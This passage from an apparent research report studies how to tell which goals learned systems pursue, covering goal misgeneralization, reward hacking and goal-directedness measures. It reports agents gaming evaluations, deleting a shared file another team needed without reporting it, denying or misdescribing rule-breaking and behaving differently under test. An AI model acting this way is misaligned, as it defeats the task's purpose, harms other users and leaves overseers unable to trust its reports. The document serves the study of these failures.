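| +1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | No |
| −1 | −1 | 3 | No |

The effect on time determines every decision, so the app's predictive expertise for time is 1. Its predictive expertise for marks is only 0.19, because knowing the effect on a student's marks reduces uncertainty about the decision from 1 bit to 0.811 bits. The app raises the average mark by 0.25 points, whereas showing the game to the right students would raise it by 0.5.

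The score of 0.19 doesn't show whether an app is pursuing a different goal or lacks information. Suppose a second app aims for higher marks and relies on a quiz that correctly predicts the direction of the effect 75% of the time. Its expertise for marks is also 0.19, and it also raises the average mark by 0.25 points. A better quiz would improve the second app's decisions but not the first's, because the first already has all the information it needs for its different goal.

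An analyst still has to choose which outcomes to measure against, because including more of them makes it easier for a policy to look expert. Extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty, so expertise measured against time and marks together is at least as high as expertise measured against either alone. In this case, the combined measure is 1. A policy needs to follow only one of the included outcomes closely to look expert.

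### When training can't distinguish two goals

A system can learn the wrong goal even if its developers reward the right one. In the best-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

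*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps of play. With the coin moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that just cycled through three ways of moving right. The difference could have come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

Measuring expertise during training would not have exposed the problem. In the training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so every move had the same potential outcomes for both goals, and any score calculated from those outcomes must also be the same. If the analyst counted only the choice between left and right, there would be no score, because an agent that always heads right has an $H(A)$ of zero, as Dr Hale does.

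The tutoring app could fail in the same way. If its effects on time and marks moved together for every student in the training data, choosing by the effect on time would give it an expertise of 1 for both. If the two effects became unrelated after the app's release, its expertise for marks would fall to 0, and so would the average gain in marks.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In the app example, if the two effects were unrelated for 2% of students, they would still agree for 99% overall. An app that followed time would then raise marks by an average of 0.49 points instead of 0.50, a loss of 2%, while its expertise for marks would fall from 1 to 0.92, a loss of 8%. Expertise falls more because entropy rises steeply when a near-certain event becomes slightly less certain. But to calculate expertise,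 the developers would have to measure marks, including for the students whose marks and time moved in opposite directions.

It is hard to predict how much variety is enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, they had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

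They also found that the wrong goal can be something other than a place. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

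### When a system follows the grader

In CoinRun, the reward was right but the training levels were too similar. In *reward hacking*, the system does well on the measure its developers chose, but in a way they didn't intend. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In one well-known example, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race.

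Researchers now measure how often this happens in AI agents, language models that carry out tasks using software tools. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

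| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. An agent that always deleted the largest files would have an expertise of 1 for the amount of space freed. The intended outcome was presumably to free space by deleting files that nobody needed, and the same agent's expertise for that outcome could be close to zero.

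In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range of cheating rates among five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer network, and the rules limited what they could attack. Every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time. The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the language model it used to look for cheating may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train them.

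The rate of reward hacking also depends heavily on the task, so a single rate for a model means little without a description of the tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks.

Seeing other agents cheat successfully can also lead an agent to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Some may have taken the instruction as permission. The effect of seeing others cheat is harder to explain away, since 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat.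 The effect carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously shown an accepted cheat and 32% among those shown an empty record.

#### Finding out what the agent did

A natural remedy is to add a second measure that the agent can't see. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried this with programming problems where an agent could easily cheat by writing expected answers into its program or editing the test files. Hidden tests improved the detection of cheating only slightly, but a language model that judged the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases.

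Asking the agent is less reliable, since the models in AISI's study didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time. They sometimes described forbidden actions as allowed, which AISI thinks could reflect real misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. This makes it hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood the task, as the CoinRun agent arguably did, or had accurate information about what its users wanted and acted on something else.

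### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In medicine, a prediction's accuracy can be a misleading proxy for its usefulness. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of the treatment's side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. The hospital then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

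The numbers below are this report's own.

| Tumour | Patients | Survivors if treated | Survivors if untreated | Treated before the model | Treated after the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 80 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 50 | 30 | Yes | No |

Using the model causes 20 additional deaths within six months, yet its measured performance improves. A standard measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.66 before the hospital uses the model to 0.75 afterwards, because withholding treatment widens the gap between the two groups.

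Measuring expertise would not reveal the problem either. The predicted effect of treatment, which is zero for slow-growing tumours and 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones, determines every decision under the hospital's new policy. The policy therefore has an expertise of 1 when measured against the predicted effect, even though it treats exactly the wrong patients.

A model's AUC can fall because doctors are using its predictions to help patients. Suppose a hospital starts giving a preventive drug, which no patients received before, to those with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's, so the model becomes worse at distinguishing patients who will have a heart attack from those who won't. If an administrator withdrew the model because its AUC fell, some patients would have heart attacks that the drug would have prevented.

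*Calibration* is not a safe guide either. A model is calibrated when its predicted chances match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% chance have it. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients now survive. This poor calibration would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was harmful, because a useful model also loses its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment makes no difference.

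Their proofs cover a simple case, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, accurate but harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects. They didn't use patient data, so their work doesn't show how common the problem is. They recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

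More careful doctors would not entirely solve the problem. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) consider a doctor whose model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. Aggressive treatment might help if the model was trained on patients who had little treatment, but comfort care would be better if those patients had the most aggressive treatment available. In their simulations, a single wrong belief about the training data could make a perfectly rational doctor do worse with a sound model than without one.

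### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward by the true measure and $J_2(\pi)$ its average reward by the proxy. The two measures are *hackable* if there are two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

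If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because skipping the kitchen loses no more value than cleaning one more of the rewarded rooms adds.

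This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well. This policy averages 1.5 on the true objective and 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so it scores higher than the random policy on the proxy even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is nearly always hackable, meaning that some change in policy raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. If a system can freely adjust its action probabilities, even within a small range, two measures are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so when neither condition holds, some small change in those frequencies raises one measure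 and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to the best possible by the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

The prospects for a useful unhackable proxy are better if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. The original paper states that one then always exists, provided that at least two policies on the list behave differently. This is false for a list of exactly two. If the true measure prefers one of them, a proxy that agrees is equivalent to the true measure, a proxy that prefers the other is hackable, and a proxy that rates them equally is useless. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line.

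A proxy that is safe for a limited system may be unsafe for a better-informed one, because the better-informed system can follow more policies. If the tutoring app can predict students' time but has no other information about their marks, the average gain in marks is half the average gain in time under every policy it could follow. The two measures therefore rank these policies identically, and training on time is harmless. If the app can also predict marks, the measures become hackable. Selecting the students whose time would rise instead of those whose marks would rise increases the average gain in time from 0.25 to 0.5 hours but halves the average gain in marks.

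Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only fault is undervaluing an excellent policy that training would never find. They give the example of a dishwashing agent that happens to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to reward hacking in practice.

#### Proxies that are good enough

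In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the premise that a designer usually chooses a proxy with some existing behaviour, the *base policy*, in mind. Under that behaviour, the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. For example, among ordinary drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times.

"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" defines a proxy as *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. It calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the slip roads onto a motorway, so the motorway traffic flowed freely but other drivers were stuck indefinitely.

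Whether a proxy is hackable in this sense depends on the base policy. Suppose the tutoring app replaces a coin toss. If both gains count as zero for students who don't see the game, the correlation between time and marks is 0.5. The coin toss has no effect on average marks and the app raises them by 0.25, so the proxy isn't hackable. Suppose instead that the app replaces teachers who show the game to 80% of the students it would help and 20% of those it would harm, without considering time. The correlation is similar, at 0.46, but the teachers raise marks by 0.3, more than the app's 0.25, so the proxy is hackable even though the app hasn't changed.

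This standard is much weaker than that of Skalse and colleagues, since a proxy passes if maximising it does no worse than existing practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this standard to prove that proxies corrected by its method aren't hackable.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $\pi_0$ for the base policy and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. Then

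$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the improvement in the true reward. On the right, the first term in the brackets is the improvement in the proxy. The second is a penalty that grows as the correlation weakens and as $\chi^2$ increases, where $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy.

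The guarantee is conservative. When the app replaces a coin toss, $r$ is 0.5 and $\chi^2$ is 1, so the formula guarantees only that average marks fall by no more than 0.22 points. They actually rise by 0.25. A developer who followed the formula would keep tossing the coin unless time and marks agreed for more than about 85% of students.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems on a proxy with and without this kind of penalty. The table gives the true reward. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

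| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five tasks, and adding the penalty reversed this. But these results use the best of several penalty strengths. A developer who couldn't measure the true reward would have no sure way to identify the best one, although the theorem suggests a value. The penalty also did little for pandemic restrictions, where most of the possible improvement required behaviour quite unlike the base policy's.

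### Expertise as a training objective

If any reward is likely to be an imperfect proxy, developers might consider training a system to maximise expertise instead. Skalse and colleagues' theorem wouldn't apply, because expertise isn't an average of rewards. But a policy and its reverse get the same expertise score, which is a more basic flaw in a training objective.

Suppose the developers of the tutoring app measure marks correctly and train it to have the highest possible expertise for marks.

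| Chance of seeing the game if marks would rise | Chance if marks would fall | Expertise for marks | Average change in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | +0.50 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.19 | +0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | −0.50 |

Training typically starts with roughly random behaviour and makes small changes that improve the score. From the middle row, moving up or down the table improves the score equally. If the app started with a slight tendency to show the game to students it would harm, training would strengthen that tendency until the app showed the game only to them. With a random start, this would happen about half the time. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a positive correlation, which rules out a proxy that is the exact opposite of the true reward.

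Developers could fix the direction by requiring, as before, that the chance of treatment never falls as the benefit rises. They could also keep an ordinary reward and add a bonus for expertise, but the bonus could do harm where the best policy treats everybody alike. In the earlier example where treatment helps every patient, turning away those who would gain least lowers the mean outcome by 1/9 but gives the policy an expertise of 1 instead of no score. If the developers counted a missing score as zero, any bonus worth more than 1/9 would teach the system to turn those patients away. Babichenko's result shows a similar danger in rewarding the appearance of knowledge, since a test of who is better informed can reduce the payoff to half of what is achievable or less.

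A bonus for expertise would not correct a bad proxy either. The app that follows time already has an expertise of 1 for time, so rewarding that expertise would change nothing. Rewarding its expertise for marks would help, but the developers would have to measure marks to do so, and they could then train the app on marks directly.

Expertise is more useful for checking a system than for training it. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. Collecting marks for every student during training may be too slow or expensive, but collecting them for a few hundred students afterwards may be affordable. If time and marks move in opposite directions for some of those students, or if researchers can change one while holding the other fixed, the app's decisions will show which one it follows.

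## Testing which outcomes a learned policy responds to

A doctor who operates on a patient never learns how that patient would have done without surgery, but developers of a learned system can often see both potential outcomes. If the system acts in a simulation, they can save the state, let the system take one action, record the result, then reload and try another. They can then calculate expertise from both outcomes, without a model to predict one of them.

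If the simulation includes chance events, the developers must decide whether to reload it with the same random numbers. Reusing the same numbers measures the action's actual effect in that run, while averaging over many runs with fresh numbers measures its expected effect. A system that can't foresee chance events will score lower when its choices are compared with actual effects than with expected ones.

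If two outcomes always occur together, as getting the coin and reaching the end did in the CoinRun training levels, resetting alone can't show which one a system follows. The test has to include cases where one can occur without the other.

### Changing one outcome at a time

A direct test works as follows.

1. List the outcomes that the system might be following.
2. Put the system in some situation and record what it does.
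3. Change the action's effect on one outcome, leave its effects on the others alone, and make sure the system's inputs reflect the change.
4. Run the system again from the same state and see whether it acts differently.
5. Repeat this for other outcomes and situations, and include some runs in which nothing changes.

The two tutoring apps in the previous section both have an expertise of 0.19 for marks, but this test can distinguish them. One follows time spent in the app. The other aims for higher marks but relies on a quiz that is right 75% of the time. Suppose students retake the quiz before each run, with fresh errors.

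| Change | Decisions that change, app that follows time | Decisions that change, app that uses the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.5% |
| Reverse every effect on time | 100% | 37.5% |
| Reverse every effect on marks | 0% | 62.5% |

Developers could use these results to work out whether an app's low score for marks calls for a better quiz or a different training objective. The runs without any change matter because the quiz alone flips more than a third of the second app's decisions.

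The test becomes harder when there are many outcomes. With ten outcomes that an action can either raise or lower, there are 1,024 combinations of effects. Changing one outcome at a time takes far fewer runs but can miss a system that responds to combinations. For example, an app might show the game only to students whose time and marks would both rise. For a student whose time and marks would both fall, reversing either effect alone would not change the app's decision. The test also can't detect a response to an outcome that nobody listed, however many runs it uses.

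Long tasks are also difficult to test. Twenty choices between two actions make more than a million possible sequences, and the effect of an early action depends on what the system does later. Developers can let the system make the later choices, but then the measured effect of the early action includes the effects of the system's later mistakes. When outcomes depend partly on chance, developers also need more runs. If a game raises a student's probability of passing from 50% to 55%, they need about 1,600 runs with the game and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

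Some changes are also so unrealistic that the system's response reveals little about its ordinary behaviour. A language model may even recognise that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that methods for inferring objectives from behaviour usually assume that the behaviour doesn't depend on how the data are collected. If a system acts differently under evaluation, a limited number of tests may not identify its objective.

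### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on the same kind of test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly stops the water well, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

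The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. These probabilities swap if researchers put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or if, instead, the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about either change will start heading left.

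So far the mouse might want the cheese or might just want to be in the right-hand square when the ice gets worse. Researchers can test this by giving out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese then has no reason to respond to the ice, but one that wants to be in a particular square still does. Kenton and colleagues use this method to separate outcomes an agent values for their own sake from those it values only as a means to something else.

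Which outcomes a policy responds to can depend on whether the system being tested includes the process that created the policy. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would work as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. Testing a finished policy in a changed environment can therefore give a different answer from retraining it there. The CoinRun agent mostly ignored the coin when researchers moved it, but agents trained with the coin in varied positions went to get it.

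Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly, but only if agents respond optimally to every change and researchers can freely alter how each variable depends on the others. These conditions are much easier to come close to meeting in software than in a hospital.

Their definition handles two cases that expertise does not. A doctor who treats everyone because everyone benefits has no expertise score, but is an agent under the definition if they would stop once the treatment became harmful. The misinformed doctor had an expertise of 1 when $X_B$ and $X_C$ always agreed, but an experimenter who changed only $X_C$ would see the doctor's decisions change while every patient's prospects stayed the same. However, the definition only determines whether a system adapts, whereas expertise measures how far potential outcomes account for its behaviour.

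### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure with degrees. They treat a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues a goal helps to predict what it does. For a single decision among $k$ actions and a utility function $U$, their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(A\mid X)-\log\tfrac1k\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid x)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]}.$$

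Here $\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary policy that pursues $U$ but is otherwise as random as possible, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it pursues $U$. The formula takes the score of the $\pi_\beta$ that best predicts the real policy and subtracts the score for guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best $\beta$ makes the imaginary mouse do the same, and MEG is 0.19 using natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, or 1 bit. The expertise of the two mice is 0.28 and 1, equal to their MEG in bits, because each mouse goes left and right equally often, which makes $H(A)$ exactly 1 bit.

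They differ for the 27 patients whose treatment effect is $X_A+X_B$. The last column shows the highest score over all possible goals that concern only the patient's outcome. MacDermott and colleagues use this maximum when the goal is unknown.

| Policy | Expertise | MEG for higher outcomes (bits) | MEG for any goal about the outcome (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if the effect is positive | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
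| Treat if the effect is negative | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Treat if the effect is odd | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Risk-averse policy | 1 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Misinformed policy | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Treat nobody | None | 0 | 0.67 |

The highest possible score is 0.67 because treatment makes no difference to a third of the patients.

If the goal is higher outcomes, MEG gives the misinformed policy and the risk-averse one the same score. The logarithm of $\pi_\beta$ is $\beta$ times the expected utility of the action, minus a term that doesn't depend on the action. So for a fixed goal, MEG depends on the policy only through its average utility, and these two policies have the same average outcome. If any goal about the outcome is allowed, MEG gives them different scores, as expertise does. But the policy of treating nobody then gets the top score, because it is perfect for someone who wants every outcome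 to be exactly 0.

Like expertise, MEG gives the same score to the best policy and the worst. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative for policies that do worse than random, but leave it out for simplicity. They also note that the unsigned score fits the idea of measuring how likely a policy's performance is to be an accident, because reliably getting the worst result is no more likely to be an accident than reliably getting the best.

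The choice of variables matters as much for MEG as it does for expertise. If the possible goals can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If analysts leave out the outcome the system actually follows, the score may be misleadingly low. MEG also covers behaviour only in situations the policy encounters. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could help distinguish real goals from outcomes that merely accompany them.

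### Capability and its use

A system can also score poorly because it doesn't use abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's results with the results it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}.$$

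For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. If it achieves 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has. The score therefore separates a lack of ability from a failure to use it, much as the earlier split between the information gap and the inference gap separates a lack of information from a failure to use it.

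Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing each part of the task separately. In the tower task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked each model just to estimate one block's height. They then simulated 10,000 tower choices with errors the same size as those in the model's estimates, and compared the results with the towers the model built. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height and carrying out a plan despite random disruptions.

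The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each task was run 30 times with three blocks, 30 times with four and 30 times with five. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and all eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference far smaller than the measurement error.

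The Gemini models generally did better when researchers led them through the same steps in a single conversation, so long conversations were not the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models ranked fairly consistently across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

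A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks motivation. The model might not have worked out how to combine the steps, although this was probably rare, judging by the logs. Developers may also have trained it to be brief, in which case taking few measurements would serve another goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A high score also doesn't show that a model shares its users' goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because behaving well may be useful to a system with other objectives.

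### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

The radiologist study separated skill from preferences by modelling both. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) takes a similar approach to three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games with a partner that followed a fixed, announced rule. Players contribute to a shared fund in the first game, contribute to avoid a possible loss in the second, and draw on a resource that can run out in the third.

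The researchers assume that a model values its own money $X$, its partner's money $Y$ and an environmental outcome $E$ according to

$$U\propto\theta_m\big[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\big]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E.$$

The weight $\theta_a$ measures altruism, and the other weights measure concern for money, equality and the environment. Suppose each token paid into the fund returns 0.6 tokens to the player who contributes it and 0.8 to the partner. Each contributed token then costs the player 0.4 tokens net, so a player who cares about money but not equality or the environment should contribute if $-0.4(1-\theta_a)+0.8\theta_a>0$, or $\theta_a>1/3$.

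A model might keep its tokens because it is selfish, because it fails to plan ahead, or because it chooses carelessly. The researchers therefore estimate five quantities in addition to the preferences: how consistently the model picks the better action, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. Each game had 500 scenarios with different incentives, and each model played 100 of them ten times and the rest once.

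The researchers also gave the models 24 written personas, such as one that cares only about the environment. For the 23 with a definite numerical target, the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.89 in the shared-fund game, 0.92 in the loss-avoidance game and 0.87 in the resource game. These correlations make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because many of the targets are extreme and easy to tell apart. Personas with intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 had average estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. The purely environmental persona had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the loss-avoidance game but only 0.42 in the resource game.

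Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five designed for the study, in which nothing depends on another player's response. The results correlated with the intended weights at 0.83. Without a persona, all three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own in these tests, but almost entirely ignored it in the games. By the calculation above, a model with the weights shown in the tests would contribute to the fund, but not one with the weights shown in the games. The gap remained in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it.

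Allowing for mistakes improved predictions of held-out choices, and a model fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another about as well as, or better than, a model that assumed the persona pursued its goals perfectly. This is good evidence that the estimates capture something stable, but Abels and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish a unique way to separate preferences from mistakes.

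### Why behaviour alone does not fix a reward

No amount of similar data would settle that division. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why formally. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. Any policy is compatible with any reward, because one can define a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward.

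Three explanations fit every deterministic policy.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | Always 0 |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else |

Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to identify the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three explanations in the table need little more information than the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of someone's desires and biases is likely to be more complicated.

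Choosing the simplest explanation also can't rule out a reward that is the opposite of the true one, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A doctor who gives a drug to exactly the patients it harms might want to harm them, or might want to help them but be using a genetic test with the labels swapped.

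The problem is milder if an observer can assume that an agent pursues its reward competently. Some ambiguity remains even then. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of rewards that all lead to the same behaviour. Let $h(s)$ be any number attached to a state $s$, and let $\gamma$ be the weight on the next step relative to the present one. Then

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

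gives the agent a bonus for arriving in a state and an equal charge for leaving it. The two cancel, so the agent behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that richer data from the same environment can't remove this ambiguity. But watching the agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects can determine the reward up to a constant.

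*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer inferring the preferences of an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from the best behaviour disappears over time, they can generally work out its preferred action in each state but nothing more. They can learn more if the agent's errors follow a known pattern in which worse errors are rarer.

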